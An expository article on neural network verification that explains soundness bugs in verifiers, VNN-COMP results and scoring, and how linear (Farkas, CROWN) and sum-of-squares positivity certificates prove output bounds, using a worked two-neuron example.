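# Positivity certificates and branch-and-bound certificates for neural network properties

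## Neural network verification and why a "verified" answer needs evidence

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network obeys a stated rule on every input in some region, not only on the inputs someone tested. The programs that do this are called verifiers. When a verifier reports that the rule holds, the user normally has to trust the program. A certificate is data supplied with the answer that lets someone else check the answer with a much simpler program. A positivity certificate is an algebraic identity that makes a bound on the network's output obvious, and a branch-and-bound certificate is a tree of cases with a short proof for each case.

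ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, includes such rules. Its networks take five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and output one of five advisories, which range from strong turns to "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the engineers' rules: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Infinitely many inputs fit that description, so simulation cannot test them all.

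### Networks, properties and queries

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, which gives its pre-activation z. It then passes on its post-activation a = ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active when z > 0 and inactive otherwise. For a whole layer k, with weight matrix W_k and constants b_k,

z_k = W_k a_(k−1) + b_k,  a_k = ReLU(z_k),  a_0 = x,

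and the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. An active neuron passes z on unchanged and an inactive one outputs 0, so once we know which neurons are active, everything that remains is linear. The network as a whole is a piecewise linear function.

Two neurons are enough to see this. Let the input x range over [−1, 1], and let

a1 = ReLU(x),  a2 = ReLU(x − 1/2),  y = a1 − a2.

The claim is that y ≤ 1/2 for every x in [−1, 1]. For x ≤ 0 both neurons are inactive and y = 0. Between 0 and 1/2 only the first is active, so y = x. Beyond 1/2 both are active, so y = x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2. The claim is therefore true, but y equals the bound everywhere from x = 1/2 to x = 1, so a proof method that overestimates y by any amount there will fail to prove it.

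Both neurons here are unstable, meaning that their pre-activations take both signs over the region. Two unstable neurons allow up to four on/off patterns, but only three occur here because the second neuron cannot be active while the first is inactive. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so up to 2^300 patterns, more than 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. The verification problem is also NP-hard in general. Verifiers therefore rely on shortcuts, each of which can introduce a bug.

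A verification query consists of a network f and a property, which is a condition on the outputs that must hold for every input in a stated region. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P picks out the region and Q is the condition; both are most often linear inequalities. It is convenient to fold the condition into a single function g, so that the property becomes

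g(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

In the two-neuron example, g(x) = 1/2 − y(x). For a classifier, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the smallest margin by which the correct class's score exceeds any other class's score. The property is that this margin is positive throughout the region of inputs that differ from a given input x0 by at most ε in each coordinate. (The paper uses > where the formula above has ≥. The two differ only at exact ties, and a proof that the margin is at least some positive constant proves both.) Restating the property this way is useful because mathematicians have long studied which functions are nonnegative on a set and how to write down a proof that they are, and those results now apply to networks.

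In practice, a query is a pair of files: an ONNX file for the network and a VNN-LIB file for the property. The VNN-LIB file describes a *violation* of the property, so whoever writes it has to negate the property first. For the example, it would specify −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1/2. If some input meets these conditions, the correct answer is SAT ("satisfiable"). Otherwise it is UNSAT, and the property holds. A small slip in the negation can change the answer. Writing y ≥ 1/2 instead of y > 1/2 flips it to SAT, because x = 3/4 gives y = 1/2 exactly.

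### One answer comes with evidence

Suppose someone had made the stronger claim that y ≤ 0.4. A verifier would answer SAT and return a counterexample, say x = 0.45. Anyone can run the network on it: a1 = 0.45, a2 = 0, y = 0.45, and the claim is dead. It makes no difference how the verifier found that input or how many bugs it contains. (For large networks rounding error can blur a very close case.)

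For the true claim, y ≤ 1/2, the same verifier prints "UNSAT" and usually nothing more. Running the network on a million inputs would give results consistent with that answer but would not prove it. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out this lack of proof in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. They add that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have reported soundness bugs in them several times.

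A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the soundness of the method on paper from the soundness of the program that implements it, and only the second protects a user. Their example comes from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, where Marabou reported every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark as verified. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, so the other tools' answers could not expose an error. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in the way Marabou used an external solver.

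### What the 2026 competition measured

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out scoring rules meant to discourage such errors. A correct answer, whether SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same values for the previous year. The true answer is unknown for most instances, so when tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has the burden of proof and is judged correct if its counterexample is valid.

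That rule is sensible because only the tool reporting a counterexample has evidence to show. But a false UNSAT answer then loses points only if some tool finds a counterexample. A team that guessed UNSAT would gain points on average whenever the chance of being caught was below 1 in 16, and on the hardest queries the chance may well be lower. The heavy penalty therefore deters mainly the errors that other tools can expose.

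On the main ("regular") track, eight of the thirteen tools received penalties. The table lists these eight and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which received none.

| Tool | UNSAT answers credited | SAT answers credited | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
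| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |

The last column, headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples (CE), so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate is the clearest case. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that post-processes counterexamples produced invalid ones, which is consistent with Agate receiving no credit for any SAT answer. Most of its 955 penalties are probably for invalid counterexamples to properties that really are false, which is not a dangerous error. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, 86 are on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and 8 are on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The published totals do not show how many of these were wrong answers and how many were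 missing counterexamples.

The column also leaves out doubtful answers that no other tool refuted. SobolBox samples inputs and optimizes from the promising ones, so the output ranges it computes can be too narrow. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition gave 204 of them the full 10 points each because no other tool refuted them. On the vision-transformer benchmark from 2023, which was still in use, ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 instances and took the top score, though it finished tenth overall. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did so on 123, and nobody produced a counterexample. ACT may have a method that suits these networks unusually well, or it may have a bug, and its score would be the same in either case.

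Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded" and say it combines several standard ways of bounding a network's outputs with a "(maybe new)" branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. It scored 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, a verifier with years of published research behind it. An older tool that Wehbe and Bak helped enter, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck's clean penalty record is evidence in its favour. But if verifiers this good can now be built in two months, most users will not come to trust them by reading their source code.

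### Testing the verifier, or checking the answer

One response is to test verifiers on instances whose answers are known. Zhou and colleagues train networks to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. Their training objective makes the network misclassify a chosen input. It also includes adversarial training, which searches for nearby inputs that fool the network and trains it to classify them correctly, so that the usual attacks fail. Their benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Any verifier that answers UNSAT on one of those instances is wrong, whatever the other tools answer. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, also part of the 2026 competition, instead encodes logical formulas with known verdicts as networks.

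Tests like these work on any verifier, without its developers' cooperation. This is an advantage over certificates, which a verifier has to be built to produce. But a test shows how a verifier behaved on the test's instances, and the user wants to know whether its answer for a particular network is correct.

Agreement between tools is also evidence, and it is quite strong on well-studied queries. For example, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each got credit for 139 UNSAT and 47 SAT answers on the 186 ACAS Xu instances. But some tools share components, so they are not fully independent. SuperSimple uses a bound-computing library from the α,β-CROWN team, and several tools call the same commercial solver, Gurobi. A bug in a shared component could make tools agree on a wrong answer. The hardest queries may also have an answer from only one tool.

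A certificate lets us check a single answer without trusting the verifier that produced it, so developers can make the verifier as large, fast and intricate as they like. A separate program, the checker, reads the query and the certificate and accepts or rejects the certificate. If the verifier has a bug, either the checker rejects the certificate or the answer is still correct. The three-case argument about the two-neuron graph is already a rough certificate, because it lists cases that cover the region and gives a line of arithmetic for each.

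SAT solving, the search for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, provides a precedent. A SAT solver that finds no such values can log each deduction it made, and a small checker then confirms every step in the log. The annual SAT competition has long required these logs, and Ladner and colleagues name proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, who worked on a separate checker for Marabou's proofs, suggest that interactive theorem provers, the programs in which people write fully formal proofs, could also use results about networks. Many of these programs already use results from automatic solvers in a similar way.

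Checking a certificate still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee the property. It includes the checker and its arithmetic, the code that reads the two files, and the files themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on an ONNX translation of the trained network, so they cannot detect errors in the translation. Suppose the translation of the two-neuron network flipped a sign and turned a2 into ReLU(x + 1/2). The output would then never exceed 0, so the claim y ≤ 1/2 would still be true, and a correct checker would accept a valid certificate for the wrong network.

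## Linear certificates: proving a bound by adding up inequalities

If several quantities are nonnegative, so is any sum of them with nonnegative weights. Both kinds of certificate build on this fact. To prove y ≤ B, we can write B − y as such a sum, and the list of weights is a linear certificate. Because a ReLU is not linear, we first replace each neuron with linear inequalities that it always satisfies.

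### The triangle relaxation

Suppose we know that a neuron's pre-activation z stays between l and u over the region. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and already linear. That leaves the unstable case, l < 0 < u, where the graph of a = max(0, z) runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). As Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, shows, the smallest convex set containing this bent line is the triangle with those three corners. Its edges give three inequalities:

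a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow from the definition of the maximum. The third bounds a above by the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). For z ≤ 0, it holds because a = 0 and the right-hand side is nonnegative. For z > 0, a = z and the inequality simplifies to z ≤ u. The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the upper edge allows −lu/(u − l). A narrower range [l, u] therefore gives a tighter relaxation.

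In the two-neuron example, the first pre-activation is x, with range [−1, 1], and the second is x − 1/2, with range [−3/2, 1/2]. The triangles are

a1 ≥ 0,  a1 ≥ x,  a1 ≤ (x + 1)/2,
a2 ≥ 0,  a2 ≥ x − 1/2,  a2 ≤ (x + 1)/4.

Three of these six inequalities, with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/2, prove that y = a1 − a2 is at most 3/4:

3/4 − a1 + a2 = [(x + 1)/2 − a1] + (1/2)·a2 + (1/2)·(a2 − x + 1/2).

Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. The x/2 from the first bracket cancels the −x/2 from the last, the two halves of a2 add up to a2, and the constants add up to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Each of the three terms is nonnegative because it is one of the triangle inequalities with everything moved to one side, so 3/4 − y ≥ 0.

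This certificate is correct but too weak to prove the claim that y ≤ 1/2. No other weights give a better bound, because the point x = 1/2, a1 = 3/4, a2 = 0 satisfies all six inequalities and gives y = 3/4. The network never produces that point, since a1 is 1/2 when x is 1/2, but the relaxation allows it.

### Bad multipliers give loose bounds, not false ones

The weights are the dual multipliers of a linear program (LP), here the problem of maximizing y under the triangle inequalities. Write each inequality as c_i(v) ≥ 0, where v lists all the variables, and choose any multipliers λ_i ≥ 0. Every v that the network can produce makes the sum of the λ_i c_i(v) nonnegative, so

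y ≤ y + Σ λ_i c_i(v).

The right-hand side is linear in v, so its maximum over the known ranges of the variables is easy to compute: each variable takes the value at whichever end of its range makes its term larger. That maximum is a valid upper bound on y for any multipliers with the correct sign. This is weak duality.

Suppose a solver stopped early and returned the multipliers 1, 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The right-hand side is then 0.7 + 0.1x, which is at most 0.8. This bound is looser than 3/4 but still valid. The checker only has to confirm the signs of the multipliers and do the arithmetic (rounding is a separate problem, covered later). Restricting proofs to this form does not weaken the best bound an LP can give, because the best multipliers reach its exact optimum.

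### Farkas' lemma

Verifiers often work by contradiction. They add the negated property to the constraints and try to show that the resulting system has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradictory linear system has a short proof of this kind. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a version suited to Marabou. It applies to constraints A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u, where V is the vector of all variables and l and u now hold bounds for every one of them. Exactly one of the following is true:

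- some V satisfies all the constraints;
- some vector w makes wᵀ·A·V negative for every V between l and u.

The two cannot both hold, since A·V = 0 forces wᵀ·A·V = 0. The substantive part of the lemma is that one of them always holds. The vector w is called a Farkas vector. To check it, we compute the row wᵀA, set each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower bound, and confirm that the total is below zero.

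Take the weaker claim y < 4/5, whose negation is y ≥ 4/5. To turn inequalities into equations we need two slack variables, s1 and s2, which measure how far an inequality is from equality, and a variable k fixed at 1 to carry the constants:

x/2 + k/2 − a1 − s1 = 0,
a2 − x + k/2 − s2 = 0,
a1 − a2 − y = 0,

with x in [−1, 1], a1 in [0, 1], a2 in [0, 1/2], s1 in [0, 1], s2 in [0, 2] and y in [4/5, 1]. The vector w = (1, 1/2, 1) combines the three equations into

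(3/4)k − (1/2)a2 − s1 − (1/2)s2 − y = 0.

The left-hand side is at most 3/4 − 4/5 = −1/20, which it reaches when a2, s1 and s2 are 0 and y is 4/5. It can never be 0, so no input gives y ≥ 4/5. This is the earlier identity rearranged. The inequality a2 ≥ 0 no longer needs its own multiplier because it is now one of the bounds. If we lower the bound on y to 1/2, the point found above with a1 = 3/4 solves the system, so by the lemma no Farkas vector exists.

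The solver can produce w with little extra work. Marabou uses the simplex method, which only adds multiples of equations to other equations. Isac and colleagues record these multiples, so when a row turns out to be contradictory, they already have its Farkas vector.

### Choosing multipliers layer by layer

General LP solvers become slow on large networks and are hard to run in parallel on GPUs. Bound propagation avoids using these solvers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, CROWN, which works backwards from the output. Suppose we have already bounded y by a constant plus a weighted sum of one layer's post-activations, with weight c_j on a_j.

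1. Where c_j is positive, replace a_j with the upper edge of its triangle.
2. Where c_j is negative, replace a_j with a lower line α_j z_j, for some slope α_j between 0 and 1.
3. Substitute z = W a + b, which expresses the bound in terms of the layer before, and repeat.

At the input, what is left is a linear function of x, and its maximum over a box lies at a corner.

The lower bound a ≥ αz is α times the inequality a ≥ z plus 1 − α times the inequality a ≥ 0, and these two inequalities are the lower edges. A backward pass therefore chooses multipliers, either c_j on an upper edge or |c_j|α_j and |c_j|(1 − α_j) on the two lower edges, respectively. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) makes this connection precise and shows that CROWN is a greedy way of choosing dual multipliers for the LP.

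In the example, a1 has weight +1 and a2 has weight −1, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 1/2),

and the maximum of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is 1/2 + α/2 + |1/2 − α|. CROWN sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For the second neuron u = 1/2 and |l| = 3/2, so α = 0 and the bound is 1. An older method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. That means α = 1/4 here and a bound of 7/8, so on this tiny network the older rule wins. On networks with thousands of neurons, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite: CROWN certified perturbations 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did.

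Neither rule depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead treat the slopes as free parameters and adjust them by gradient steps to improve the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. In this example, it would converge to α = 1/2 and recover 3/4, the LP optimum. Gradient descent may not find the best slopes, but by weak duality every α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add multipliers for the inequalities that splitting into cases introduces.

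### What an outsider would need

All of this assumed that l and u were correct. Suppose a bug made the verifier record u = 1/4 for the first neuron, whose true upper bound is 1. The upper edge would become a1 ≤ (x + 1)/5, and with α = 1/5 the pass would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 3/10, although y = 1/2 at x = 1/2. The multipliers would all be nonnegative and the sum would be right, but one of the inequalities in it would be false. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current α,β-CROWN verifier computes its bounds, and the paper's soundness theorem likewise assumes that the local relaxations are valid.

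In the first layer a checker can read l and u off the input region. Deeper in the network, each l and each u is itself a bound that needs a proof, and CROWN gets it by running a separate backward pass that treats the neuron as the output. (These extra passes are why the cost for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³ and not as mn³. Even so, Zhang and colleagues could handle more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.) The checker gets the weights, the region and the property from the query. To repeat the argument it also needs

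- l and u for every hidden neuron, including the stable ones, because the claim that a neuron is stable rests on them;
- the slopes α used in the final pass;
- the slopes used in the pass behind each l and each u.

The last item is by far the largest. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons. If every neuron were unstable and every bound had its own slopes, there would be up to 75,000 slopes, compared with 300 for the final pass. The verifier could save only those 300 and let the checker recompute l and u by a fixed rule such as CROWN's. But the checker would then do more work, and its ranges might be too wide to prove the final bound. This is a real risk with α-CROWN because Xu and colleagues also optimize the intermediate bounds, which is how their method can get tighter results than an LP solver that takes l and u as fixed.

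Isac and colleagues instead store one Farkas vector for each current bound, showing how to derive that bound directly from the initial bounds. When the solver tightens a bound, it updates that bound's vector by adding up the vectors of the bounds it used. For n variables and m equations, the storage is proportional to n·m, however many times the solver tightens the bounds. Some deductions use the ReLU and do not follow from the equations. For instance, since z ≤ a, an upper bound of 5 on a is also an upper bound on z. The certificate records these deductions as lemmas, each naming a rule built into the checker.

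### The gap that no multipliers close

The bound of 3/4 in the example is the best that the triangles can give, but the true value is 1/2. Salman and colleagues measured how large this gap is on real networks. They solved LPs for every neuron to find the tightest l and u that the relaxation allows, and then solved the final LP exactly. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The table gives results for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The percentages are bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε per pixel.

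| Training | ε | Attack finds at least | Exact solver proves at most | Best triangle bound | Greedy multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, optimal multipliers improve on greedy ones by about nine percentage points but still leave a large gap. The exact solver had an hour per image and sometimes ran out of time, so the true figures there may be lower than its bounds. The third row is much better because the training method penalized looseness in this relaxation. So the barrier matters most for the majority of networks, which are trained without verification in mind.

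Salman and colleagues also proved that attaching a multiplier to the exact equation a = ReLU(z), instead of using triangles, gives a best bound equal to the best triangle bound.

Relaxing more than one ReLU input at a time does help. Consider max(x1, x2) on the unit square, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 although the maximum is 1, because it treats x1 − x2 as a single number and discards its relation to x2. But ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 on the square, and adding x2 to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes all such inequalities for one neuron, given the weighted sum that feeds it and the range of each input. They do not help in the two-neuron example, where each neuron has only one input, so we have to relax both neurons together. The smallest convex set containing every triple (x, a1, a2) that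 the network produces has corners (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1, 1, 1/2). At these corners a1 − a2 is 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so the joint relaxation proves the claim.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations do not always succeed, however much computation they use. In their counterexample, the first layer maps the square [−1, 1]² onto the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The next layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every point (u1, u2) in that set. But any convex set that contains both spike tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. Even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, and scaling the output weights can make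 the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers jointly does not make the method exact in general. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of the network with layers that only copy their input, adding enough of them that no jointly relaxed block of layers spans both halves. The argument works even when a block can cover any fixed fraction of the network's depth short of the whole. They call the result a universal convex barrier and have formalized their proofs in the proof checker Lean. They also show that a layer-by-layer joint relaxation becomes exact once the region is cut into pieces that each stay convex through every layer. The three cases that settled the two-neuron example by hand are such pieces, and the triangles are unnecessary on each of them.

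## Positivity certificates: proving a bound by an algebraic identity

A linear certificate multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number and adds up the results. A positivity certificate may also multiply inequalities by polynomials and by each other, as long as every term stays visibly nonnegative. *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for function algebras over ordered fields* (Kim, Gehret and colleagues, 2026) describes such a certificate as an identity that lets us see that a function is positive on a set. The additional multiplications let us keep the ReLU exact instead of relaxing it to a triangle, and one line of algebra then proves y ≤ 1/2 for the two-neuron network.

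### Sums of squares

The simplest visibly nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares. For example,

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (1 − x²/2)² + (3/4)x⁴,

so the left-hand side is never negative. Unfortunately, not every nonnegative polynomial has such a form. David Hilbert showed in 1888 that there are exactly three cases in which it always does. JuMP's *Sum-of-Squares Programming*, part of the documentation of an optimization toolkit, lists them: polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree 2, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables.

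The first explicit counterexample came only in 1967, from Theodore Motzkin:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

M is nonnegative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares of polynomials. If it were, comparing the extreme powers on both sides would show that each squared polynomial q can contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². Squaring such a q produces x²y² only as (xy)², so the coefficient of x²y² in the sum could not be negative, whereas in M it is −3.

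Emil Artin found the way around this in 1927. Every nonnegative polynomial f becomes a sum of squares after multiplication by the square of some nonzero polynomial h. For Motzkin's polynomial h = x² + y² works:

(x² + y²)²·M = (x² − y²)² + (x² + y² − 2)²·(x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + x²y²).

The right-hand side is a sum of four squares, so M ≥ 0 wherever h is not 0, and at the origin M = 1. In general, h may need a very high degree. *Certificates of positivity for real polynomials* (D'Andrea, 2026) quotes an upper bound of 2^(2^(2^(d^(4^n)))) on the degree of h for a polynomial of degree d in n variables.

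### Encoding a ReLU exactly

A ReLU is not a polynomial, but three polynomial conditions describe its graph. The equation a = max(0, z) holds exactly when

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition leaves only a = 0 and a = z, and the two inequalities exclude the smaller of these. The inequalities are the two lower edges of the triangle. The quadratic equation replaces the upper edge and, unlike that edge, makes the encoding exact. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) builds a verification method on this encoding.

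For the two-neuron network, let u = a2 − x + 1/2, which is the second neuron's post-activation minus its pre-activation. The conditions are

1 + x ≥ 0,  1 − x ≥ 0,  a1 ≥ 0,  a1 − x ≥ 0,  a2 ≥ 0,  u ≥ 0,
a1(a1 − x) = 0,  a2·u = 0.

The points (x, a1, a2) that satisfy all eight constraints are exactly those the network produces. Let p = 1/2 − a1 + a2, which equals 1/2 − y. Then y ≤ 1/2 holds exactly when p ≥ 0 on this set. The same step works for any ReLU network, using one quadratic equation and two inequalities per neuron. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) writes an output as cᵀy, and a number γ is a valid upper bound on it exactly when the polynomial γ − cᵀy is nonnegative on the set.

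### One identity for the two-neuron network

The following identity holds for all real numbers x, a1 and a2:

p = 2p² + 2·a1·u + 2·a2·(a1 − x) − 2·a2·u − 2·a1·(a1 − x).

The last two terms are 0 on the network because they are multiples of the two equations. The first term is twice a square, and the second and third are products of quantities that the encoding requires to be nonnegative. So p ≥ 0, and therefore y ≤ 1/2, without splitting into cases.

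To check the identity, we expand each term and add up the coefficients.

| Term | 1 | a1 | a2 | a1² | a2² | a1·a2 | x·a1 | x·a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p² | 1/2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·a1·u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2·a2·(a1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −2·a2·u | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −2·a1·(a1 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
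| Sum | 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is 1/2 − a1 + a2, which is p. (The monomials x and x² have coefficient 0 in every row.)

This check covers infinitely many inputs in finitely many steps, without running the network. Two polynomials agree at every real point exactly when their coefficients agree, and there are only ten monomials of degree 2 or less in three variables, so comparing ten pairs of fractions determines whether the identity holds everywhere. The multipliers of the equations can have either sign, but the checker must confirm that the multipliers of the inequalities are nonnegative. It must also confirm that every factor is one of the network's constraints.

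The identity does not use the constraints 1 + x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, so it proves y ≤ 1/2 for every real x, which is stronger than the original claim. The stronger bound is correct, since y stays at 1/2 beyond x = 1.

The term 2·a2·(a1 − x) is also 0 on the network, because the second neuron is active only when the first one is, and then a1 = x. This fact follows from the constraints but is not one of them. The term is still needed because the identity must hold at every point of three-dimensional space, and it doesn't without the term.

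### Three theorems about when certificates exist

A Positivstellensatz is a theorem that guarantees a certificate of a given form. Below, the set is described by inequalities g1 ≥ 0, …, gm ≥ 0, and σ with any index denotes a sum of squares. An equation h = 0 can be written as the pair h ≥ 0 and −h ≥ 0. Zhao and Gan (2026) point out in *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin* that any polynomial λ equals ((λ + 1)/2)² − ((λ − 1)/2)², so sum-of-squares multipliers on h and −h are equivalent to one arbitrary polynomial multiplier on h.

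| Theorem | Form of the identity | Assumption on the set | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krivine (1964) and Stengle (1974) | s·f = f^(2ℓ) + t, where s and t have Schmüdgen's form | none | f ≥ 0 on the set |
| Schmüdgen (1991) | f = σ0 + Σ σi·gi + Σ σij·gi·gj + …, up to the product of all m constraints | closed and bounded | f > 0 on the set |
| Putinar (1993) | f = σ0 + σ1·g1 + … + σm·gm | Archimedean | f > 0 on the set |

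The Krivine–Stengle theorem is the most general and extends Artin's idea from the whole space to a set. If f were negative at a point of the set, s·f would be at most 0 there while the right-hand side would be positive, so no such point exists. *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) starts from an equivalent version for contradictions, in which polynomial constraints have no common solution exactly when some combination of them adds up to −1. This version is the polynomial counterpart of Farkas' lemma for linear constraints.

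The multiplier s on the left makes the best bound harder to find. The goal is usually the smallest B for which B − y ≥ 0, but s·(B − y) then multiplies the unknown B by the unknown coefficients of s. The search is no longer a semidefinite program, so one has to guess B, test it and guess again.

Schmüdgen's and Putinar's forms avoid this problem because they have f alone on the left-hand side. Only Schmüdgen's form allows constraints to be multiplied together. With six inequalities, as in the two-neuron network, it has 2⁶ = 64 multipliers, one for each product of constraints (including the empty product), while Putinar's form has seven. Laurent and Slot (2021) note in *An effective version of Schmüdgen's Positivstellensatz for the hypercube* that Putinar's form is more common in practice.

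Neither theorem applies to a function that equals 0 somewhere on the set. Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations*, state both theorems for f + ε, where f ≥ 0 and ε is any positive number. In the two-neuron network, p is 0 for every x from 1/2 to 1, so neither theorem guarantees the exact identity above. The identity has Schmüdgen's form because it contains the products a1·u and a2·(a1 − x).

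### What the products contribute

Raghunathan and colleagues used the lowest-degree version of Putinar's form, in which each inequality gets a constant multiplier, and wrote the input range as a quadratic constraint, here 1 − x² ≥ 0. For the two-neuron network this proves

3/4 − a1 + a2 = (1/4)(1 + x − 2a1)² + (1/4)(1 − x²) − a1(a1 − x) + (1/2)u + (1/2)a2,

and so y ≤ 3/4, the same bound as the triangles give.

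An averaging argument shows that no certificate of this kind can prove a bound below 3/4. Let x be −1 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, let a1 = ReLU(x), and let a2 = 0. Both equations hold at both points. The inequality u ≥ 0 fails at x = 1, where u = −1/2, but the average of u is 0, and all the other inequalities hold. If we average both sides of any certificate for y ≤ B whose inequalities have constant multipliers, every term on the right has a nonnegative average, so B is at least the average of a1 − a2, which is 3/4. The argument fails for certificates that use the product a1·u, because its average is −3/8, and such a certificate can prove a smaller bound.

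(Raghunathan and colleagues found that for a single ReLU on its own the triangle is tighter than their relaxation. The advantage of theirs lies in treating several neurons jointly, and the two-neuron network happens to be a case where that brings nothing.)

Raising the degree of the multipliers does not make Putinar's form reach exactly 1/2 here, because an identity must also hold at points that satisfy the equations but violate the inequalities. The polynomial p is 0 on the line a1 = x, a2 = x − 1/2. The part of this line between x = 1/2 and x = 1 belongs to the network's graph, so all terms of a Putinar certificate are nonnegative there. They add up to 0, so each of them is 0. Therefore σ0 and the multipliers of a1, a2, 1 + x and 1 − x vanish on that segment, and hence on the whole line.

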